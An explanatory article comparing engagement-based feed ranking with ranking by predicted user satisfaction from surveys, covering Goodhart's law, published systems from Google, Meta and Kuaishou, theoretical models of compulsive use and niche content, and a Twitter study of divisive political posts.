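# Is predicted user satisfaction a better ranking target than engagement?

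## Engagement ranking, satisfaction surveys and proxies

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from far more than anyone could look through, and puts them in order. Social media, video and music services, news apps and online shops all use them. Most rank items by predicted engagement, meaning what a user is expected to do with an item, such as click, watch, like, comment or share. Over the past decade, several large platforms have added predicted satisfaction as a ranking target. They ask a small sample of users what they thought of an item, train a model on the answers, and use it to estimate what other users would have said. How much this changes is in dispute. Predicted satisfaction may come closer than engagement to what people value, or it may be a subtler proxy with failures of its own.

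### How a feed ranks by predicted engagement

When someone opens an app, the recommender first gathers candidate posts, typically from accounts the person follows and from elsewhere on the platform. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the person is to like each post, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results into one score, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. X (formerly Twitter) describes its main feed in roughly these terms in the documentation for its code. Twitter had already released its formula in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that no major social media platform had published one before.

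The weights given to likes and replies can decide which post ranks higher. In an invented example, a user has a 20% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it, while for a second post the chances are 5% and 4%. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 20, the first post scores 0.4 and the second 0.85, so the second ranks higher even though the user is four times as likely to like the first. By choosing 20, the designers have decided that a reply is strong evidence of something valuable.

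Early recommender systems relied on users' ratings. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's write-up of a 2020 workshop, describes how GroupLens, one of the first recommenders, asked readers of online discussion groups in the 1990s to rate posts with a single keystroke, and how Netflix started with star ratings. Few people would rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to data that users produce anyway, such as clicks and purchases.

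Platforms kept ranking by engagement because it brings people back. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), they care about engagement mainly as a means to retention, which is whether users return, measured in sessions or active days. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what staff from seven platforms and a group of academics knew about the subject. The public evidence it lists includes two experiments from 2020 in which a roughly chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The ranked feeds in such comparisons use many terms besides predicted engagement, so engagement can't account for the whole difference, but nobody at the workshop behind the paper seems to have doubted the direction of its effect.

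### Clicks and watch time without value

A ranking model trained on clicks can promote videos that disappoint viewers. YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendation system explains this lesson, which the company had learned ten years earlier, with the example of a viewer who wants to see highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks a video whose title and thumbnail promise footage, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. She tries the next recommendation and gets another fan talking. Both clicks counted as successes. A model trained on such clicks learns to predict that the thumbnail will attract viewers, so the feed offers the video to more people.

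Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014) describes the same loop for links. Headlines that withhold the point attract many clicks, and those clicks move the posts higher in the feed. But when Facebook surveyed users, they preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to click.

YouTube responded in 2012 by rewarding watch time as well as clicks, and views immediately dropped by 20%. Watch time catches the fan's bedroom video if the viewer leaves after a few seconds, but not if the fan keeps promising the footage and she sits through eighteen minutes of talk. Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, described such a viewer, waiting for a payoff that never comes, in a September 2026 interview covered by PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. YouTube's earlier account gives a simpler example of a viewer who stays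 up late watching random videos and would rather have spent the time learning a language.

All these cases lack user value, which is how much an item benefits the user by the user's own informed and considered judgment. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, add that a person may reply to a post out of anger or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They still treat engagement as evidence of value, and consider an explicit like better evidence than a click.

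Platforms earn money from attention, which may explain why they build feeds that users regret. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a more basic problem is the assumption that users' behavior reveals what they want. If so, a platform that relied on this assumption would build a feed its users regret even if it cared only about their happiness.

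### Asking people about items

A ranking system that drops engagement needs something else to rank by. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) argues that if social media recommenders should not optimize for engagement, someone has to say what they should optimize for. One answer is to go back to asking users how satisfied they are.

Platforms usually measure satisfaction with item-level surveys, which ask a small random share of users about one specific item. Tens of thousands of people a day were already rating Facebook stories from one to five stars by how much they had wanted to see them, according to Zhang and Chen's *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016). In 2019 the company began asking "Is this post worth your time?" YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos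 rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Facebook Reels asks users to what extent a video matches their interests, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026).

Platforms can use surveys to collect what people say about an item, in addition to recording how they engaged with it. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, explains that Facebook wanted survey responses because people answer largely outside their immediate reaction to the post. Our Wimbledon viewer, for example, clicked hoping to see tennis, and if asked afterwards, she can report that she saw none. Surveying a random sample of users also helps because a small minority produces most of the engagement on a typical platform. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people can game engagement, whereas the platform decides who gets a survey.

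These questions measure different things, though. A person can find that a video matches her interests perfectly and still think it a poor use of an evening. When a company says it ranks by satisfaction, the meaning of that claim depends heavily on which question it asked users.

### From user value to ranking score

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of one that nobody can measure, such as user value (V). Stated satisfaction (S), the answer a user gives when asked about an item, is a proxy for V. Predicted satisfaction (Ŝ, read "S-hat") is a satisfaction model's estimate of S for a user who wasn't asked about the item. The ranking score, which orders the feed, normally uses Ŝ as one of its inputs.

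S can differ from V because survey answers depend on what people know and how the question is worded. YouTube acknowledges that someone may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. That viewer's S is high, but her V may be low or negative because it depends on informed judgment. On wording, participants in a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues found that "worth your time" is a low bar that barely separates somewhat worthwhile content from very worthwhile content, and that five-point scales rarely get answers other than fours and fives. Some kinds of people are also more likely to answer surveys than others.

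Ŝ can miss S because survey answers are scarce. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between its predictions and users' actual answers at around 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual star ratings are erratic, so no model would get near 1, but with a correlation that low, a model could be relying heavily on the wrong features. Some of those features come directly from engagement. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes combining survey results with, among other things, the engagement a post has received, and Meta's Reels model takes the main ranking system's existing predictions as inputs. Clickbait that the engagement model overrates may therefore be somewhat overrated by Ŝ as well.

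Finally, the score can differ from Ŝ because platforms combine Ŝ with other predictions. Meta says that videos with high predicted interest get a "modest boost", and Gupta wrote that engagement would remain one of many signals in Facebook's feed. A platform can survey its users every day and still rank its feed mostly by engagement. Retention also affects how predictions are weighted, because platforms often want the weights that bring the most people back.

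Engagement ranking also has a chain, which runs from V to what users do, then to a prediction of what they will do, then to a score. Surveys plausibly improve the first step, from V to observation, because an answer is better evidence of value than a click. But they make the next step, from observation to prediction, worse because there are far fewer answers than clicks and other behavior to learn from. Meta collects thousands of survey responses a day for its video feeds, while YouTube's system learns from some 80 billion signals a day. Whether the gain outweighs the loss is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between cat videos and politics. Several platforms told the workshop that the same prediction model performs unevenly across kinds of content.

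### Goodhart's law

Any proxy tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. This problem is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization itself breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguish four ways this can happen.

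*Regressional* Goodhart arises because selecting the highest values of an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Some of the ten videos with the highest predicted satisfaction are there only because the model overrated them.

*Extremal* Goodhart arises when optimization reaches a range where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. If a model learns from ordinary clips that viewers rate moving stories highly, it may fill the top of the feed with tragedies more harrowing than any its raters saw.

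In *causal* Goodhart, the optimizer intervenes in a way that changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Satisfied viewers often subscribe to a channel, so a platform that subscribes viewers automatically may raise its model's predicted satisfaction scores without making anyone more satisfied.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. For example, a creator who knows that the survey appears right after the video might end the video by asking viewers for five stars.

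The misleading Wimbledon thumbnail, like most clickbait, is an adversarial case, but the variants often occur together. Some should worry a designer more than others. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental, because every inexact measure has it, and write that "it cannot be avoided". But *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest form to beat, since someone who knows how noisy a proxy is can discount its high values. In a feed, this discount changes the order only if the predictions are noisier for some items than for others. Extremal effects are harder to foresee, because the relationship between proxy and goal can look sound everywhere anyone has checked and then change abruptly.

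### Two positions and two questions

Some researchers argue that asking people gives a better target because it captures their judgment. Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, cite clickbait as proof that a click does not make an item good, and they worked with Meta staff on a feed that responds to what users report over several months. Cunningham and colleagues list wider use of item-level surveys among the most promising near-term strategies. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) states most directly that questionnaire answers, though scarce, represent satisfaction more accurately than behavior does. Some of that accuracy follows from the definition. If satisfaction means what people say when asked, their answers will measure it better than clicks do, but this does not narrow the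 gap between what people say and V.

The other camp holds that any learned measure of satisfaction is one more proxy, so a platform that replaces clicks with Ŝ is still optimizing a proxy. The core of the argument is Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that no choice of measure escapes the regressional effect. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues more broadly that overemphasizing metrics of any kind causes harm, which would apply to satisfaction scores too. Even the workshop paper, which is favorable to surveys, remarks that predicting survey answers is "no different in principle from predicting engagement".

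Much of the disagreement arises because the two camps are mostly answering different questions. One is whether predicted satisfaction is a better target than engagement, and even a flawed proxy can easily be better. The other is whether predicted satisfaction stays good as optimization pressure rises, meaning as the system searches further or trains longer to push its target up. Choosing the best of ten candidates applies far less pressure than choosing the best of ten million from creators who have spent a year learning what scores well. A proxy could beat engagement comfortably under light pressure and do no better than engagement, or worse, under heavy pressure. How bad the results get depends partly on how often the proxy makes very large errors. In the simple model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), optimizing harder may just stop helping, or it may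 do active harm.

Comparing predicted satisfaction with engagement requires evidence from current feeds, such as the 2022 experiment, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which Smitha Milli and her co-workers asked Twitter users about posts in their own timelines. Evidence about robustness is harder to get, because someone has to optimize the target more strongly and check the result against a measure the system was not optimizing. Today's feeds provide little evidence of this kind, because engagement has been a main target for well over a decade and publishers and creators have adapted to it, while survey predictions have often entered the score as a modest correction.

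## How a predicted survey answer enters the ranking score

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, a 2021 Google paper by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, is one of the fullest public accounts of a satisfaction model in use. They rebuilt part of a large commercial recommender to favor items users were likely to rate well, and tested it on live traffic for over a month. The paper describes each step between the survey and the recommendation, so readers can see how much the system still relies on engagement.

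### From a star rating to a reward

Like the feeds described earlier, this recommender gathers candidate items before it ranks them. The researchers changed one of the several generators that nominate candidates, not the final ranker. That generator uses reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number, called a reward, for each action and becomes more likely to repeat actions with high rewards. Here the action is nominating an item, and the reward had previously measured only engagement.

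The survey asks users to rate an item from their recent history on a scale from one to five. About 2% respond, so only about one in thousands of recorded interactions has a rating. User studies had indicated that a four or five means the user was satisfied and a lower rating means they weren't, so the researchers converted each rating to "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". Most ratings are high, perhaps because people prefer to answer about things they liked, so a model could do well by predicting that every user is satisfied with every item. To prevent this, the researchers gave each unsatisfied answer three to five times the weight of a satisfied one in training, then rescaled the predictions to match the real proportions of satisfied and unsatisfied answers.

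They also checked whether ratings add information beyond behavior, using more than two million rated interactions. The median share of an item that people completed was higher for items with higher ratings. But people who had completed the same share often gave very different ratings.

To predict the missing ratings, the researchers added a small network, called a prediction head, to the existing recommender. The recommender already summarizes each user's history as one list of numbers and each item as another. The head uses both lists to estimate the probability that the user would give the item a four or five. The head has few ratings to train on, but the lists let it benefit from what the recommender has learned from much more engagement data. Training on ratings adjusts the head but not the lists, so a few erratic answers can't disturb the rest of the system.

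The prediction then enters the reward:

R = E × Ŝ if Ŝ is above 0.75, and R = 0 otherwise.

E is the engagement the system recorded, such as time spent, and Ŝ is the head's estimate. The system computes this reward after the user has consumed the item, so only Ŝ is a prediction. Early in training the reward is E alone, because a poorly trained head could mislead the generator.

### What the threshold changes

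A simplified example with three videos shows what the formula rewards.

| Video | Watch time | Predicted satisfaction | Reward without threshold | Reward with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0 |
| B | 4 minutes | 0.90 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| C | 12 minutes | 0.78 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

Without the threshold, A scores almost twice as high as B, although its viewers are less likely to be satisfied. The threshold removes A, but C still scores far higher than B because its viewers watch three times as long. B would need about 10.4 minutes of watch time to match C. Watch time mostly determines the ranking of videos above the threshold, because Ŝ can only vary between 0.75 and 1 there. The highest prediction is therefore worth at most a third more than the lowest, while watch times can easily differ by a factor of ten.

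The threshold made a large difference in the live experiments. When Christakopoulou and colleagues multiplied engagement by Ŝ without the threshold, unsatisfying engagement fell but satisfying engagement did not rise significantly. They also tried raising Ŝ to a power, which widens the gaps between predictions. In the example, B overtakes C at the eighth power, by 1.72 to 1.64. Higher powers helped slightly without the threshold but made no significant improvement with it.

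With a hard threshold, a small prediction error can greatly change an item's reward. If the head has overestimated C's satisfaction by 0.04, a correct estimate would reduce C's reward from the highest to zero.

### The month-long test

The new generator increased five-star survey answers by 0.48% and reduced one- and two-star answers by 1.89%, compared with a generator trained on engagement alone. The researchers thought these answers covered too few interactions to judge the system by, so they relied on "satisfied engagement", which combines recorded engagement with a predicted rating for every item a user consumed. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23%, while unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%.

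The last two figures use predictions from a second satisfaction model with different inputs and a different design. This is better than evaluating the prediction head with its own predictions, but both models predict answers to satisfaction surveys, so they may share some errors. The researchers suggested that similarity between the models might also explain why predicting a yes or no worked better than predicting the star rating, because the yes-or-no target was closer to how they had trained the second model.

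The actual survey answers are therefore more convincing evidence, and they moved in the same direction. So did some actions the prediction head did not use as inputs or targets, with likes up 0.53%, dislikes down 1.11% and dismissals down 3.03%. All these effects are small, as expected when only one of several generators changes. A later conference version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, reports the same test and numbers.

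The system seems much better at removing bad items than at finding good ones partly because low ratings are rarer. If half of all answers were five stars and 12% were one or two stars, the reported changes would amount to nearly the same number of answers, about 0.24 and 0.23 percentage points.

### Engagement inside the formula

Google kept engagement as a factor in its reward, and other platforms keep it in other ways. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a system that Meta researchers built for video recommendations on a large social media platform. The system adjusts the platform's existing ranking score using a predicted survey answer, expressed as a probability. If the probability is above 0.76, the video receives a fixed boost. If it is below 0.38, the video receives a penalty that grows as the probability falls. Between the two, the score stays the same.

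A video at 0.77 therefore gets the same boost as one at 0.99, and the old score determines which comes first. The researchers set the thresholds so that about 80% of predictions in the boost range would be right, and about 60% in the penalty range. About two in five penalties would therefore go to videos that didn't deserve them, which is a good reason to keep the adjustments modest.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, uses survey answers mainly to train its ranking model. In *SAQRec* (2024), Zhang, Shi and colleagues trained a satisfaction model on questionnaires and used its predictions as extra training labels for Kuaishou's recommender. They compared the satisfaction model to the reward models that AI chatbot developers train on human feedback. They wrote that the primary goal of real recommenders is "to boost user engagement, specifically by increasing user clicks", and that questionnaires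 could help with that.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes Kuaishou's 2026 system, which has two branches, one that learns from behavior and one that learns from answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Only the behavior branch produces the live ranking score. An extra term in the training objective pushes that branch to rank videos that users called satisfying above those they called dissatisfying.

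The team varied the strength of this push in offline tests, which measured how well the model ordered videos by users' questionnaire answers. Results improved at first, but too much emphasis on the answers made the model worse at predicting them. The team's explanation is that the extra emphasis weakened what the model learned from behavior. Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those, or less than one answer per 10,000 views. With so few answers, a model probably needs behavior to predict satisfaction at all.

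### Behavior as an input

All the satisfaction models described so far use behavior in some form. In Google's offline tests, time spent was a weaker predictor than the item's identity, but adding time spent to the item's and creator's identities improved the predictions considerably. Meta's Reels model builds on the main system's existing predictions, and the model of Bakhshi and colleagues combines predicted engagement with information about the content, the user's past interactions and negative feedback.

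Ŝ still differs from predicted engagement. An engagement model treats a long watch as a success, whereas a satisfaction model can learn from survey answers when a long watch indicates satisfaction. This matters when the same behavior can mean opposite things. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines satisfaction with the AI-written summaries that search engines now place above their results. In ordinary search, reading a result for more than 30 seconds is a good sign. Below an AI summary, it may mean that the summary failed to answer the question, or that it made the user curious to read more. The researchers trained a model on users' ratings to distinguish these two cases.

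A feed's satisfaction model can easily learn from a few survey answers that people generally watch good videos for longer, but it needs more answers to learn the exceptions. For example, a viewer who waits eighteen minutes for promised footage that never appears has much the same watch time as one enjoying a documentary. Her survey answer should correct the ranking, but a model with few such answers may well score the video too high.

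Engagement can also affect who gets asked. Kuaishou's 2026 questionnaire appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that people judge something they have seen. But people who swipe away immediately never see the questionnaire. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their surveys regardless of whether the user had watched or skipped.

Statistical corrections can partly offset the bias from missing survey answers. *SAQRec* (Zhang et al.) estimates the probability of getting an answer for each user and video, and gives more weight to answers that were unlikely. An answer that was half as likely as another gets twice the weight. This works if the model can estimate those probabilities, but it cannot recover the opinions of people who had no chance to respond.

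### Questions chosen because they predict retention

A platform can ask about a video in dozens of ways, and its choice of question affects what it optimizes. At the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, while others did not. The result depended on the question's wording and on how the platform defined retention. In 2024, the organizers knew of no clear public evidence on whether survey models correlate with long-term retention.

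In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi and colleagues provide some evidence, though only over short periods. They wanted a question that would predict whether users come back, so they asked users how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like a given post. They collected 63,708 answers across 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they ran separate surveys asking whether a video was worth the user's time and how well it matched their interests.

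They then trained a model to predict whether each person would return the next day. The baseline version used engagement from the past 28 days, activity on the same day, and information about the user and the content. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen returning user higher than a randomly chosen user who doesn't return. Random guessing would get an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

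The baseline AUC was 0.830. Adding the answer about returning raised it to 0.860. Adding the "worth your time" answer gave 0.828, and adding the interest matching answer gave 0.838, but neither change was significant. The question about returning helped most with users who had little engagement history, raising AUC for them from 0.630 to 0.700.

Unsurprisingly, people's answers about whether they will return predict whether they do. But a good predictor of retention may be a poor measure of user value. Someone who opens an app every night and wishes she didn't can truthfully say she is "very likely" to return. A platform using this study's test would drop the "worth your time" question, which at least asks her to judge value, and keep the question about returning, which measures her habit.

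The researchers mainly reply that their survey measures something engagement doesn't. They found that the mutual information between the survey answers and each engagement signal (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) was below 0.15. The improvement in AUC supports their claim, since the baseline already included a lot of behavioral data.

However, this reply concerns survey answers, while the feed uses predictions of those answers. The model that makes the predictions relies partly on predicted engagement. If an answer has little to do with engagement, predicted engagement can't help the model much in predicting it, and the prediction may miss whatever was distinctive in the answer. The researchers also acknowledge that the low overlap is partly due to the difference between asking people and watching what they do. Even an answer unrelated to likes or watch time can reflect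 a habit of coming back.

In a 14-day live test, the system increased sessions per user by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Like rates rose by 0.169% and skips fell by 0.188%. Complaints changed more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. The researchers chose their survey question for its link to retention, but the test gives much stronger evidence that the system reduced unwanted content than that it brought people back. They write that their results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects".

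Platforms also select survey questions for agreement with measures other than retention. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms had tried different wordings to find one that correlated with their existing measures of content quality. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Kuaishou's 2026 team took higher-than-usual engagement among satisfied viewers as a sign that its questionnaire was valid. This is a sensible way to detect a broken survey, but a question whose answers often contradicted engagement would do badly on it, even though that question might be the most useful one to add.

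### How closely predictions match answers

Platforms rarely publish how well their models predict survey answers. The typical correlation of about 0.2 reported at the workshop came from a single platform, which said better results were possible in certain cases. At a correlation of 0.2, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers.

Weak predictions can still improve a feed on average. If predictions and answers both followed a bell curve, the 10% of videos with the highest predictions would get answers averaging about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect. That gain matters over thousands of recommendations, although choosing the videos with the highest predictions also favors those whose predictions are too high.

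Meta published more detailed figures for its Reels model in January 2026, and at least one news report garbled them. Social Media Today wrote that the surveys had improved the system's alignment with users' true interests from 48.3% to more than 70%. Those numbers come from two different measures. Meta had compared its new model with the rules it previously used to infer people's interests:

| Measure | What it means | Earlier rules | Survey model |
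|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of videos picked as a match that users agreed were a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of videos users called a match that the method picked | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | Share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The 48.3% is the old rules' precision, while "more than 70%" appears to be the new model's accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable. Precision rose by about 15 percentage points and accuracy by 12.

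The three measures together imply that users called about 39% of the surveyed videos a match, though Meta didn't say so. A rule that always predicted "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rules but about 11 percentage points less often than the survey model. The correlation between the yes-or-no predictions and the yes-or-no answers works out to roughly 0.14 for the earlier rules and 0.41 for the survey model. The second figure is about twice the one from the workshop, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the workshop figure may refer to answers on a longer scale. Users said that more than a third of the videos the survey model predicted to be a match were not a match.

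### When satisfaction and engagement rise together

Companies have reported gains in both satisfaction and engagement from recent live tests. In a Meta test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings for Reels rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Kuaishou tested its 2026 system for seven days in two parts of its service. In one, satisfied answers rose by 0.929%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.652%, and watch time rose by 0.563%. In the other, satisfied answers rose by 0.531%, dissatisfied answers fell by 1.129%, and watch time rose by 0.456%. *SAQRec* also increased watch time in an earlier seven-day test.

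Some platforms use surveys mainly to find out what users don't want. *USM* (2024) describes a model trained to limit negative experiences. The model reduced reports by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the rate at which surveyed users called content inappropriate by 2.06%.

A feed that suits people better will get higher ratings and more watch time, which would explain the joint gains. But companies are much more likely to launch and publish changes that raise both than changes that make users happier and reduce watch time. The published tests therefore can't show how often satisfaction and watch time conflict, or which one a platform would choose if they did. They do include new answers from real users, which are a stronger check than a model's own predictions.

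Answers about interest matching did not significantly help Bakhshi and colleagues predict who would return the next day, yet Meta reports that ranking Reels partly by predicted interest improved retention. Both can be true, because one person's answer about one video may be a weak predictor of whether they return tomorrow, while a change to every video in their feed could still affect whether they do. A platform that kept only the questions that predict retention could therefore discard one that would have improved its feed.

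## What changes when posts are ranked by what users say they want

Company tests rarely show what happens when satisfaction and engagement conflict. Outside researchers have studied such conflicts with mathematical models and by asking people about the posts in their own feeds. Ranking posts by their answers seems to change what a feed shows, most clearly for political posts, though the answers introduce biases of their own.

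### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg and colleagues introduce their model with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host assumes the guest enjoyed them and refills the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been the right choice, but a host who only watches how much people eat can't tell the two cases apart.

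In the model, a user views items one at a time, and two selves share control. If an item hooks her impulsive self, she moves on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, her reflective self decides whether to stay. The model counts only the reflective self's benefit as her utility, which makes utility close to user value. Four quantities determine how a session goes:

- v is the average value of an item while her reflective self still wants more.
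- W is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that her reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive self, which the researchers call "moreishness".

Her reflective self wants 1/(1−q) items on average. After that, she gets nothing from the feed and loses W with every item, but she can't leave until an item fails to hook her. This takes another p/(1−p) items on average. So:

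Session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If her utility would be negative, she doesn't open the app. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.75, so she wants four items.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a platform tuned this feed to maximize session length, sessions would run to about twelve items, the point at which the user gains nothing by visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing session length always has this result when moreishness is the only thing that varies. If the platform pushes slightly past that point, she stops visiting and engagement drops to zero, much as users quit an app "cold turkey" after months of heavy use.

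Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that loosely fits this explanation. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. The most important of these terms penalized clickbait and ad-filled sites. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active.

Sessions can also get longer because the content is better. If better content raised q to 0.875 and nothing was moreish, the user would again view eight items, but her utility would be 16 instead of 4. Session length alone can't distinguish these two feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximizing engagement works nearly as well as maximizing utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. But even without moreishness, maximizing engagement can favor a long series of instructional videos over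 a short one that would have been enough.

### Surveys as a test of the feed

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of feed a platform has. They don't propose ranking posts by the survey answers, because there are far fewer answers than clicks. A platform could check whether changes that raise engagement also raise survey scores. If those changes usually lower the scores, the platform should rely less on engagement.

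The platform could also survey people after a session and compare their answers with the session's length. In the model, utility eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. Another option is to ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the example with p at 0.80, the user wanted to view four items but viewed eight. The researchers warn against simply minimizing this gap, because people who never open the app also have no regrets about how long they stayed.

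Questions about single items would work well as a test here but poorly as a ranking target. In the eight-item session, half the items come after the user has had enough. If asked whether each item was worth her time, she would say "no" much more often than in the four-item session, so her answers would show that the feed had got worse. But the same video can be welcome as the third item and a waste of time as the seventh, so a satisfaction model would have to learn which features make users want to keep watching, or account for how long the session had lasted.

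The model assumes that users know roughly how much they gain from visiting. Someone who overestimates that gain would keep coming back after her utility had become negative, and her return visits would look like satisfaction.

### Videos that nobody gets to rate

Engagement ranking can also fail by never showing people what they would like most. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) study a platform that offers two items at a time, from which the user picks one or neither. In their model, popular items are fairly good for everyone, while niche items are extremely valuable to a few fans and mildly unpleasant to everyone else, so their average value is zero. They prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform that maximizes engagement should never show a niche item, which means it never finds out who the fans are.

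Engagement records whether a user picked an item but not how much she gained from it. In the model, if a popular item has a value of 1, users pick one of the two popular items about 84% of the time, so even a perfect recommendation could raise engagement by only 16 percentage points for a fan of a niche item. But if one user in a hundred is a fan, the niche item has a value of 99 to her.

Besbes and colleagues propose that a platform offer one item of each type at first, then switch to two popular items once a user's choices suggest that she isn't a fan. If the platform cares almost as much about the future as about the present, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. If it cares only about the present, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29.3%.

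These gains are so large partly because of the model's assumption that a niche item is worth more to each fan when it has fewer fans. The results show that users can lose a lot of value even when engagement differs very little, but they aren't an estimate of the loss on any real platform.

A survey would only partly solve this problem. A fan who saw a niche video could rate it five stars, which would give the platform more information than a click. But the scale stops at five, and a system that only checks whether the rating was four or higher would treat her favorite video like any other decent one. She also can't rate a video the platform never shows her. The researchers' solution is to show people more varied items, which doesn't require a survey.

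### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with what its users said they wanted. In a version for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that they had found almost no earlier studies of how well ranking algorithms satisfy stated preferences. They ran the experiment in February 2023, although Cunningham and colleagues date it to 2022, and a journal published the study in 2025.

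The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, mixed together in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

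The table shows, in standard deviations (SD), how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one. A standard deviation measures how much the answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
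| Readers' view of their own political side | +0.08 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Most of these differences are modest. If hostility followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 SD would mean that a random tweet from the engagement feed was more hostile than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 57% of the time. The difference was larger for the anger that authors expressed in political tweets, which was 0.75 SD higher in the engagement feed.

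The last two rows matter most for choosing a ranking target. Users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent did not indicate that users liked its political tweets less.

A satisfaction survey would have revealed the problem only if someone had looked at political tweets separately. A platform that tracked only average satisfaction across all tweets would have seen its algorithm ahead by 0.06 standard deviations and might have concluded that there was no problem.

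### A timeline built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranks by stated preference. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets they had asked a person about as 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new timeline, with ties broken at random.

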